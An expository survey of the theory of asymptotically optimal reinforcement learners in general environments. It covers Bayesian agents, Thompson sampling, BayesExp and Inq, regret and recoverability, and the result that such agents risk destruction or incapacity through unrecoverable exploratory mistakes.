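# Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learners and unrecoverable mistakes during exploration

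## Learning in an environment where some mistakes are final

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, which are programs that take actions one after another and learn from reward. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a number, the reward, and it uses the record so far to pick actions that bring more reward. At first it has no information about which actions bring high reward, so it has to explore, trying some that may turn out badly.

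Most of the theory of exploration assumes that a bad action does little lasting harm. In a video game the program can lose and start again, and in the standard mathematical models it can always return to an earlier state. A robotic vehicle that has crashed can do neither, and as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, superb driving afterwards does not make up for the crash. Permanent errors are a particular problem for agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that under one assumption about the environment, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

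### One life, without resets

At each time step $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The sequence never restarts, so the agent is not put back at its starting position after a failure.

The *history* is the full record of actions, observations and rewards up to the present step:

$$h_{<t} = a_1 o_1 r_1 \, a_2 o_2 r_2 \dots a_{t-1} o_{t-1} r_{t-1}$$

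A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history, written $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. The rule stays fixed even when the agent learns, because a learning agent is one whose policy gives different action probabilities after different histories. For example, a single policy can prescribe one kind of behaviour for histories shorter than a hundred steps and another for longer ones.

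An *environment* gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action, $\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$. Multiplying the policy's and the environment's probabilities across all steps of a history gives the probability of that history, and "with probability 1" below refers to the resulting distribution over histories.

*General environments* are all the environments with computable probabilities. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an environment that shows the agent nothing and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the number of the current step. No model with finitely many states can represent this environment. The reason for considering such a large class is partly philosophical. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that if the physical universe is computable,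 perhaps with some random noise added, then the class of computable environments is the largest one of interest.

To compare policies one needs a measure of how well a policy will do from a given point on. The *value* of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards weighted by a discount schedule $\gamma_t$ whose sum is finite:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\!\left[\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} r_{t+2} + \dots}{\Gamma_t} \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} + \dots$$

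Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the discount weight still to come, keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without this division, every value would shrink to zero as time passed, and all policies would look equally good in the limit. The optimal value $V_\nu^*(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy can reach from that history. The most common discount schedule is geometric, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

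The *effective horizon* is the number of steps that hold all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the horizon is 44 steps; with 0.99 it is 459. Under geometric discounting, the horizon stays the same as the agent ages. Under $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, it grows. The remaining weight at step $t$ is exactly $1/t$, so the 1% horizon is $99t$, which is 990 steps ahead at step 10 and 99,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. Lattimore and Hutter defend growing horizons by comparison with people, who generally become less short-sighted with age. The choice of discount schedule determines which guarantees a learner can have.

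### Ways back and traps

Much of reinforcement learning theory uses Markov decision processes, models in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Such an environment is *ergodic* if the agent can get from every state to every other. For example, a cleaning robot on a single floor with all the doors open may waste an hour in a room that was already clean, but it loses only that hour because it can still reach every other room.

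Now add a staircase that the robot can fall down and cannot climb. The lower floor is a *trap*, a situation from which some better situations can never again be reached. (Cohen and colleagues use the word for any set of states with no exit to the rest, which would also cover a place of permanent high reward. The narrower sense is the useful one here.)

In a general environment, the history grows at every step, so no situation ever strictly recurs. We therefore identify a trap by a lasting drop in the optimal value, $V^*$. Suppose the robot can earn a reward of 0.8 per step upstairs and at most 0.1 per step downstairs. After the fall, $V^*$ drops from 0.8 to 0.1, and no later policy can raise it.

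### Acting optimally in the long run

An agent that starts in ignorance cannot act optimally from the first step. The natural demand is that it should do so eventually, whichever environment of the class it happens to be in. Lattimore and Hutter turned this into two definitions. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment $\nu$ of the class,

$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

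and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the same gap, call it $\Delta_k$ at step $k$, vanishes when averaged over time:

$$\frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_t}{t} \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, work with a further version, asymptotic optimality *in mean*, which asks that the expected gap at step $t$ go to zero:

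$$\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})\right] \to 0$$

Cohen and colleagues illustrate strong and weak asymptotic optimality with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Pulling arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise nothing, while arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3. The agent's pulls never change these odds, so there is no trap, and with geometric discounting the optimal value is 2/3 at every step. Strong optimality requires the probability of pulling arm 1 to approach 1, while weak optimality requires only that the share of pulls on arm 1 approach 1.

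The difference is easiest to see by following a few policies that prefer arm 1 and stray from it in different ways. Each pull of arm 0 costs a third of a reward on average, so the gap is

$$V_\nu^* - V_\nu^\pi = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\, P(a_k = 0 \mid h_{<t})$$

The first example is a policy that pulls arm 0 with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, using a fresh random draw each time. The gap is at most $1/(3t)$, so the policy is strongly optimal in this bandit. It still pulls the worse arm infinitely often, because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ diverges. Lattimore and Hutter describe a strongly optimal agent as one that must eventually stop exploring, but they were considering deterministic policies in deterministic environments. Random exploration can continue forever, provided it becomes rare and its timing can't be predicted from the history.

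Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a policy that departs from the optimal action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In the bandit above, it would pull arm 0 ten times in the first thousand steps, a share of 1% that keeps falling, and it is weakly optimal. But at every power of two the gap is at least $(1-\gamma)/3$, about 0.033 for a discount factor of 0.9, so the policy is not strongly optimal. It is not optimal in mean either, because the schedule is deterministic and the expected gap at those steps has the same lower bound.

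A policy can also deviate from the optimal one in long runs. Suppose that at each step $t$ it starts a run of 50 pulls of arm 0 with probability $1/t$. The probability that it is in a run goes to zero, so it is optimal in mean. The fraction of time it spends in runs also goes to zero, so it is weakly optimal. It is not strongly optimal, because the runs never stop, and one step into a run the gap is about 0.33 (again with a discount factor of 0.9), or half the optimal value.

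Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other, and the literature does not always distinguish them carefully. A Thompson sampling agent draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and acts on it for an effective horizon before drawing again. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, and the thesis explicitly leaves open whether it is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly optimal, but the result they cite is for optimality in mean.

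All these definitions measure the agent's value and the optimal value from the same history, the one the agent has produced. This matters a great deal in environments with traps, but not in a bandit, where the past has no effect on what is still available.

### Heaven or hell

In a simple example, an agent chooses between two actions at the first step. One leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, and the other leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The agent's later actions have no effect, and nothing it can observe before choosing distinguishes the two actions.

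Suppose the agent goes to hell. At step 2 its value is 0, and the optimal value from that history is also 0, since no policy can get out. The gap is zero from step 2 onwards, so the agent counts as asymptotically optimal in all of the senses above. Every policy is asymptotically optimal in this environment, including one that chooses its first action by tossing a coin. When Lattimore and Hutter introduced the definitions, they remarked that an agent that actively works its way into an inescapable hell would qualify as optimal, and called the problem a seemingly unavoidable consequence of learning in non-ergodic environments.

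*Regret* measures the loss from the beginning instead. It is the reward that the agent has forfeited, compared with a reference policy that started where the agent started. With the best policy for the environment $\mu$ as the reference, the regret after $T$ steps is

$$R_T(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

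In the version of heaven or hell that Plaut and colleagues use, rewards differ only from the second step on, so an agent in hell has a regret of $T-1$ after $T$ steps. After 1,000 steps, it has missed all 999 units of reward it could have earned, yet it still counts as asymptotically optimal. In Leike's thesis, rewards differ from the first step, so the regret is $T$.

A regret guarantee worth having is *sublinear*: total regret grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step goes to zero. The thesis uses heaven or hell to show that no agent can have such a guarantee in general environments, and credits the example to section 5.3.2 of Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence. The argument needs two environments. In $\mu_1$ action $\alpha$ leads to hell and $\beta$ to heaven, and in $\mu_2$ the two are swapped. Both are trivially computable, so any class of general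 environments contains them. Before its first action the agent has no data, and its policy must therefore give $\alpha$ the same probability $p$ in both. Its regret is then

$$R_T(\pi,\mu_1) = p\,(T-1), \qquad R_T(\pi,\mu_2) = (1-p)(T-1)$$

The two figures add up to $T-1$, so at least one of them is $(T-1)/2$ or more. Randomising the choice can split the loss between the environments but cannot remove it. More computing power or a faster learning method would not help either, because the agent already learns everything there is to learn from one action, and it cannot use that knowledge if the action was wrong.

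Cohen and colleagues describe asymptotic optimality as a much weaker result than low regret, which is fair in environments with traps, where the agent only has to do as well as it still can. But low regret does not guarantee strong optimality. In the bandit, the policy that strays at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only about 3.3 after a thousand steps, growing with the logarithm of time, yet it is not strongly optimal. Regret adds up losses over a lifetime, so a few well-spaced mistakes add little to the total. Strong optimality is judged separately at each moment, without counting anything the agent can no longer change.

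Sublinear regret is possible in narrower classes of environments, where the known bounds depend on how easily the agent can recover from a mistake. For Markov decision processes, the unavoidable regret grows with $\sqrt{SAdT}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $d$ is the diameter, roughly the longest time the agent needs to travel from one state to another. A trap makes the diameter infinite, so this expression no longer gives a finite bound on regret.

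For larger classes of environments, Leike and colleagues connect asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret by assuming *recoverability*. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy for the first $t-1$ steps and another follows the optimal policy. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the optimal values they can expect from step $t$ onward goes to zero as $t$ grows. In the heaven-or-hell environment, the difference stays at 1. If the environment is recoverable and the discount schedule's effective horizon grows more slowly than time, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean also has sublinear regret.

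Even an environment in which the agent can always walk back may not satisfy the recoverability assumption. Under geometric discounting the horizon stays fixed, so a ten-step walk back takes away the same fraction of the agent's value however long the agent has been running. Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret. For example, with a discount factor of 0.5, two steps of reward 1 followed by 0.2 forever have a value of 0.8, while a steady reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. The optimal policy takes the first option and, if there is no way back, receives 0.3 less per step than the steady option from the third step on.

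## The case for agents that learn every environment

Researchers kept asymptotic optimality as a goal mainly because the alternatives do worse in general environments, even though it looks like a poor goal when an agent can make an unrecoverable mistake and still count as optimal. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, considers eight possible definitions of an optimal agent and settles on this one.

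Two of the eight criteria, maximum reward at every step and optimal behaviour from the first step, are too demanding for an agent that doesn't know its environment. *Pareto optimality* is too weak. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In general environments every policy meets this condition, because for any policy and any challenger, there is a computable environment that leads both to a point where they differ, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first policy's preferred action and 0 forever for any other.

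Bayes optimality, along with an equivalent variant, means having the highest expected value under a *prior*, a set of weights for how plausible each environment is before any data come in. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore behave badly if its prior is bad. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, the thesis constructs a "dogmatic" prior that puts most of its weight on environments that behave normally while the agent follows that policy and give reward 0 forever once it deviates. A Bayes-optimal agent with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from it. It never learns that deviating would have been harmless, because the environments that punish deviation look exactly like the harmless ones until it deviates.

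The remaining candidate criteria do not depend on a prior. The heaven-or-hell example rules out sublinear regret. The class of environments is so large that an agent probably also cannot meet a deadline for being nearly optimal with high probability. That leaves asymptotic optimality, which the thesis calls the only criterion that is both nontrivial and objective.

A more direct argument for asymptotic optimality is that its definition excludes losses the agent can no longer avoid. So if an agent is not even weakly asymptotically optimal, there is a computable environment in which it may keep losing reward it could still get, and its average loss does not vanish however much data it collects. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) argue in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that we can still require a learner to make the best of whatever situation it is in. But Leike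 and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case there is something valuable inside.

### Bayesian agents stop exploring

In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal, although Bayesian agents had been the obvious candidates for asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent gives each world-model $\nu$ (a hypothesis about its environment) a prior weight $w(\nu)$, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as the history grows, and takes the action with the highest expected value under them. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, does this over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, and Orseau's result showed that it is not.

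The thesis restates the proof. Consider an environment $\mu$ with a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 and an exploratory action that leads into a long corridor with no reward. The corridor lasts for nearly the whole effective horizon, so if the agent enters at step $t$, its value is at most $1/t$. Suppose that a Bayesian agent in $\mu$ entered infinitely often. Its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, so the estimate would have to approach zero at the steps where it enters. But $\mu$ is deterministic and the agent's observations never contradict it, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. Under $\mu$ the agent could always get 1/2 by staying out, which keeps the estimate at $w(\mu)/2$ or above. This contradiction means that after some step $t_0$ the agent never enters the corridor again.

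In a second environment that matches $\mu$ up to $t_0$ and then gives the maximum reward for exploring, the agent never notices the difference, and the gap stays at 1/2 forever. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". A Bayesian agent learns the value of its own policy, but this does not tell it the current value of the policies it has given up on.

### What deterministic agents can achieve

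Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any agent could do better. They considered deterministic computable environments and deterministic policies, which assign a single action to each history. They first showed that no such policy is strongly optimal for any computable discount schedule.

Two environments with a discount factor of 0.9 illustrate the argument. In the first, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. Just before the agent plays "down" three times in a row, its value is at most about 0.36, while the optimal value is 0.5. A strongly optimal policy can therefore do this only finitely often, so there is a step $T$ after which it never does it again. The second environment is the same, except that after $T$ the third consecutive "down" and every further one give a reward of 1. The policy produces the same history in both environments and never receives more than 1/2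 per step, while always playing "down" has a value of at least 0.81. The policy's value in the second environment therefore remains at least 0.31 below optimal.

Their second result is that no computable policy is even weakly optimal. If a policy is computable, so is an environment that computes the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action and 0 for that one. The policy then receives 0 at every step, when it could receive 1.

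The third result is that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal for far-sighted agents with the discount schedule $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$. Under this schedule, the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. An environment can have a reward that the agent reaches only by exploring for as long as it has already lived, for example from step 1,000 to step 2,000. If the agent keeps exploring for such stretches, they take up too much of its life for the average gap to vanish, but if it stops, it misses the reward.

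For geometric discounting, though, Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent. It keeps a list of all computable deterministic environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. At step $t$ it also starts, with probability $1/t$, a burst of about $\log t$ uniformly random actions. Because the true environment is on the list, the agent switches models only finitely many times before settling on one. If acting on that model caused a lasting loss of reward, a burst would eventually happen to match the truly optimal actions for a whole effective horizon, and the outcome would contradict the model.

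This may take a very long time. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and the 1% horizon of 44 steps, a burst has about one chance in 18 trillion of hitting the right sequence. If the logarithm is natural, bursts don't reach that length until around step $10^{19}$. The agent is also not computable, because no program can list the computable environments. A program with a random number generator can run the agent for narrower classes that a program can list, such as finite-state Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

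### Why occasional random actions are not enough

Practical reinforcement learning often uses a simpler method, $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration. At each step the agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon_t$ and otherwise does what seems best. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, it explores infinitely often, and the average reward it loses per step by exploring goes to zero.

Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that this can miss dynamics visible only once every $2^t$ steps. For example, suppose that an agent earns 1/2 per step, and that pressing a red button at step 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or any later power of two raises its reward to 1 forever. At other times the button does nothing. The expected number of exploratory actions at those steps is

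$$\frac{1}{1024} + \frac{1}{2048} + \frac{1}{4096} + \dots = \frac{1}{512}$$

so with a probability of more than 99.8% the agent never explores at any of them. At each power of two it passes up the better reward again, which violates strong optimality. Slower decay does not solve the problem, because rarer openings defeat it in the same way. If $\varepsilon_t$ does not decay at all, the agent pays for exploration forever.

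Weak optimality allows gaps as rare as these, but an agent that explores with single random actions can still fail to achieve it. Suppose instead that after step 1,000 the button works whenever the agent presses it twice in a row. The probability of exploring at both step $t$ and step $t+1$ is about $1/t^2$, and these probabilities add up to about 0.001 from step 1,000 on. An agent whose beliefs never favour the button will almost certainly earn half of what it could for the rest of its life. This is why Lattimore and Hutter made their agent explore in bursts.

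### Thompson sampling

The three best-known agents for stochastic general environments all use Bayesian beliefs to choose how they explore. They assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment $\mu$ is among the agent's world-models and starts with a positive weight. This weight can fall through bad luck, but with probability 1 it doesn't go to zero. This is because its reciprocal, $1/w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$, is a martingale in the true environment, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one, and a nonnegative martingale converges to a finite limit with probability 1. The probability that the true model's weight ever drops to a tenth of its starting value is at most 10%.

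Thompson sampling acts on one randomly drawn world-model at a time, keeping each one for an effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, where $\varepsilon_t$ slowly goes to zero. The agent has no separate exploration mode, and explores whenever it draws a model under which some untried course of action looks best.

The thesis explains why this works by sorting the models into three groups. Models in the first group have optimal policies that are also nearly optimal in the true environment, so drawing one does no harm. Models in the second group predict more reward than the true environment can give. When the agent acts on one of these, it receives less reward than predicted, and the model loses weight. Models in the third group predict too little reward, and acting on one may reveal nothing, because its predictions can come true. But the true model keeps its weight, so the agent also keeps drawing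 good models, and then it earns more than the third group predicted was possible. Over time both kinds of misleading model lose their influence.

That argument is enough for deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, a lower reward than expected may be due to chance, so the full proof measures how far the models' predictions differ along the agent's history and shows that the expected difference goes to zero.

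The result is optimality in mean under any discount schedule, with weak optimality left open, as noted above.

Leike and colleagues show by example that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. An agent earns 1/2 per step by playing $\beta$. For every $k$, it has a model in which playing $\alpha$ twice after step $k$ leads to a better reward. The agent can never rule out all of these models, so it tries $\alpha\alpha$ infinitely often. The true environment has no better reward, so the best move after the first $\alpha$ is to turn back, but the agent has committed itself to the sampled model's plan and plays $\alpha$ again. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 each time.

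An agent can also lose a lot of reward by learning everything. In another example from the same paper, there are $n$ possible bandits with $n+1$ arms each. Arm 1 always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one other arm gives 1, and the rest give 0. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, a Bayes-optimal agent always pulls arm 1. With 100 bandits and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it loses 1 unit of reward in 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 50 units.

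### BayesExp

BayesExp comes from Tor Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis. It separates exploring from collecting reward and uses *information gain* to switch between them. The information gain from a stretch of experience $h'$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs after it and before it, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t}h') \,\log \frac{w(\nu \mid h_{<t}h')}{w(\nu \mid h_{<t})}$$

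An agent can calculate how much it expects its beliefs to change, even though it can't know in advance which way they will change. At each decision point, BayesExp calculates the largest expected information gain that any policy offers over the next effective horizon. If this gain is above a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, which slowly goes to zero, BayesExp follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step.

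Exploration becomes rare because there is only so much to learn. The total expected information gain over the agent's life can't exceed the entropy of the prior,

$$\mathrm{Ent}(w) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\log\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

which for 1,024 equally likely models is 10 bits. If each burst has an expected gain of at least 0.1 bits, the agent should expect no more than 100 bursts. In general, it expects at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)/\varepsilon_t$ bursts up to step $t$, each at most $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps long. The share of time spent exploring goes to zero if

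$$\frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{\varepsilon_t \, t} \to 0$$

The thesis reports that BayesExp is weakly optimal under this condition if the horizon never shrinks. A suitable threshold exists whenever the horizon grows more slowly than time. When the agent is not exploring, no policy offers much information over the horizon, so its predictions are nearly right both for the policy it follows and for those it rejects. Orseau's Bayesian agent lacked this accuracy about the policies it rejected.

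### Inq

BayesExp can still commit to a long burst of exploration that loses a lot of reward, and the value of its policy drops each time. Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, avoids such commitments. Cohen and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and proved that it is strongly asymptotically optimal.

Inq considers *expeditions* of every length. An $m$-step expedition is the plan for the next $m$ steps that has the highest expected information gain, $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$. At each step the agent may start an expedition, continue one that it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps earlier, or take the Bayes-optimal action. For each possible expedition, it takes the next action with probability

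$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that sets how strongly the agent responds to information. The first term keeps the total probability of exploring from exceeding 1. The second makes the agent explore less when it expects to learn less.

The agent has to choose an expedition again at every step to complete it, which makes long expeditions extremely rare. The agent chooses a three-step expedition with probability at most 1/36 at each step, so it completes one with probability at most about 1 in 47,000. For a ten-step expedition, these limits are 1/1,100 and about 4 in $10^{31}$. The proof only requires the probabilities to be positive, and they are as long as there is something to learn.

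An expedition with probability $\rho$ per step runs to the end with probability at least $\rho^m$, and its expected information gain is at least $\rho/\eta$. It therefore contributes at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$ to the information the agent expects to gain. The total is finite if the prior has finite entropy, and Cohen and colleagues obtain the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \rho_t^{\,m+1}\right] \le \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}$$

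where $\rho_t$ is the probability of starting an $m$-step expedition at step $t$. A sum with a finite expectation is finite with probability 1, so $\rho_t$ must go to zero for every length $m$. Since $\rho_t$ can only vanish if the expected information gain does, even the most informative plan eventually has almost nothing left to reveal. The agent's predictions are then nearly correct for any course of action over any fixed number of steps. Its Bayes-optimal action is nearly optimal in fact, it explores with a probability close to zero, and the gap closes.

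The red button example shows Inq's advantage over $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration. Suppose that in one of Inq's models, the button works at powers of two. The model keeps its weight until the agent tests it, so the expected information gain from pressing is no smaller at step one million than at step 1,024. The probability of pressing depends on what the agent still has to learn, so it doesn't shrink just because time has passed.

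Cohen and colleagues also tested approximate versions of the three agents on grids with a single reward dispenser, averaging over 50 simulations. The agents did about equally well on a 10-by-10 grid. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq and BayesExp beat Thompson sampling, probably because the Thompson agent often drew a model in which the dispenser was beyond its planner's reach, and then moved at random. These results are evidence that information gain is a useful guide on a grid, but they don't test the theorem, because the planner looked only six steps ahead.

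### Inq and the 2011 impossibility result

Lattimore and Hutter state in their abstract that no agent can be strongly optimal, but their proof covers only deterministic policies, so it does not contradict the theorem about Inq. The proof relies on a step $T$ after which the policy never again plays "down" three times in a row. A stochastic policy need not have such a step. For instance, if it plays "down" with probability $t^{-1/4}$ at step $t$, the probability of three in a row is about $t^{-3/4}$. This probability goes to zero, so the reward lost to exploring vanishes. But its sum over all steps is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent keeps playing three downs in a row and will find a reward if one becomes available after them. In 2016, Leike and colleagues still listed the existence of a strongly optimal stochastic policy as an open question.

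The positive result has two restrictions. First, Inq needs a bounded horizon, meaning that for every $\varepsilon$, some fixed number of upcoming steps always holds all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but $1/(t(t+1))$ does not. If the horizon grows, the agent's concerns may extend into the future faster than it can learn about them, and Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent could then be strongly optimal. Second, Inq is computable with a finite set of models but not over the full class. The 2011 result on computability extends to stochastic policies, since an environment can reward whichever action the policy is less likely to take.

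### Assuming that mistakes can be undone

None of these theorems prevents an agent from ruining its prospects while it learns. The usual response is to assume that it can't. Most theoretical work does this by requiring an ergodic environment, and much practical work does it with resets, which return the agent to a starting state after each episode. The recoverability assumption introduced above is broader because it also covers environments in which no state ever recurs. In symbols, it requires that

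$$\sup_\pi \left|\, \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi^*}\!\left[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\right] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\!\left[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\right] \right| \to 0$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for $\mu$.

Leike and colleagues derive their sublinear regret theorem from optimality in mean and recoverability. An agent that is optimal in mean gets nearly the best value available from where it is. Recoverability means that this value is nearly as high as the one the best policy would have had. The proof then converts discounted values into plain sums of reward, with an error on the order of the effective horizon, which becomes negligible compared with $T$.

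The theorem also needs discount weights that are positive and decreasing, with a horizon that grows more slowly than time. An agent that gives some steps no weight may behave terribly at those steps. If the horizon grows in proportion to time, the agent may repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring. If the horizon doesn't grow at all, recoverability fails in quite ordinary environments, as the ten-step walk back showed. The schedule $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ falls between these two cases. Its 1% horizon is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 steps at step one million. A ten-step walk back takes up 5% of the remaining weight at the earlier point and 0.5% at the later one. With any growing horizon, recoverability holds in every finite-state environment where the agent can always get from any state to any other, even if it can't fully observe the state.

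The agent with the strongest optimality guarantee, Inq, does not have the widest regret guarantee. Its proof needs a bounded horizon, and under a bounded horizon an environment is not recoverable if the agent needs time to retrace its steps. BayesExp is only weakly optimal, and the regret theorem requires optimality in mean. Thompson sampling is the only one of the three agents that these results show to have sublinear regret in environments where retracing steps takes time.

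Whether the assumption is fair depends on the task. It holds in a bandit under any discount schedule, because past pulls don't affect what is available. It is also reasonable for a video game the program can restart, a simulator, or a search for mathematical proofs, where a failed attempt wastes only time. It is much less reasonable for a vehicle, or for any machine that can break itself or something it can't replace. Resets help only with what they restore, so returning a robot to its starting position doesn't heal a person it has injured.

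The best defence of the ergodicity assumption is that a sublinear regret guarantee requires something like it, to exclude cases like heaven or hell. Cohen and colleagues accept that their negative results justify the assumption in this sense, but they deny that it is a harmless simplification. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise usually does only slightly worse when the noise has a different distribution, but an algorithm designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in a real one, because the assumption rules out catastrophes. The agent also can't safely test the assumption by experiment, since the direct way to find out whether it can leave a situation is to enter it.

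## Why trying everything ends in destruction or incapacity

Plaut and colleagues point out that an untried action could lead to paradise or to disaster, so an agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. An asymptotically optimal agent, which has to become optimal in every computable environment, must try the action even though it may be a trap. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption, such an agent keeps exploring until it has either destroyed itself or lost the ability to destroy itself.

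### Contexts, events and access

Stating the theorem requires precise definitions of "destruction" and "ability". A *context* is a set of finite histories, such as all histories in which the latest observation was a red light. It occurs at step $t$ if the history so far is in the set. The theorem uses only *decidable* contexts, which a program can always recognise correctly.

An *event* is a set of infinite histories, and it happens if the agent's complete history belongs to the set. Every context has a matching event, "this context occurs at some point", but some events have no matching context. For example, no finite history can establish the event "the red light never comes on".

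An event $E$ is *accessible infinitely often* if there are a computable deterministic policy $\pi^E$, a decidable context $\tau$, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that $\tau$ occurs infinitely often and, every time it does,

$$P_\mu^{\pi^E}(E \text{ happens within } k \text{ steps} \mid h_{<t}) \ge \varepsilon$$

In other words, opportunities to bring about $E$ keep arising, a program could recognise them, and following a fixed procedure at each one would succeed with at least a fixed minimum probability. An event that fails this condition *becomes inaccessible*. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* once its own destruction has become inaccessible.

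"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" deliberately leaves destruction undefined. Readers who want a simple definition can take it to mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its observations and rewards. But the paper notes that a simple definition may be too weak. For example, an agent may have arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine, and on some theories of personal identity it has then survived.

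For sceptics, they show that destruction can in principle be formally defined. A person at a computer terminal is, in principle, a probability distribution over outputs given inputs. Destruction can then be defined as the set of histories that at some point would make this person answer yes with probability above 90% when asked whether the agent seems to have been destroyed.

This definition also fits the condition for access better than the simple ones do. An event happens "within $k$ steps" if the history up to then is enough to establish it, whatever comes later. No finite history can establish that all future rewards will be 0, because a later reward is always possible. If destruction were defined that way, it would be inaccessible from the start and the theorem would be trivial.

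### The No Heaven assumption

The theorem assumes that the value of the agent's policy in the true environment $\mu$ does not approach the maximum. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption *No Heaven*:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

The No Heaven assumption still allows the maximum reward infinitely often, because a value near 1 requires near-maximal reward for almost the whole effective horizon. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets a reward of 1 on nine steps out of every ten and 0 on the tenth. Its value peaks at about 0.94, just after each zero, and the environment satisfies No Heaven. The heaven-or-hell environment violates the assumption if the agent has any chance of choosing heaven.

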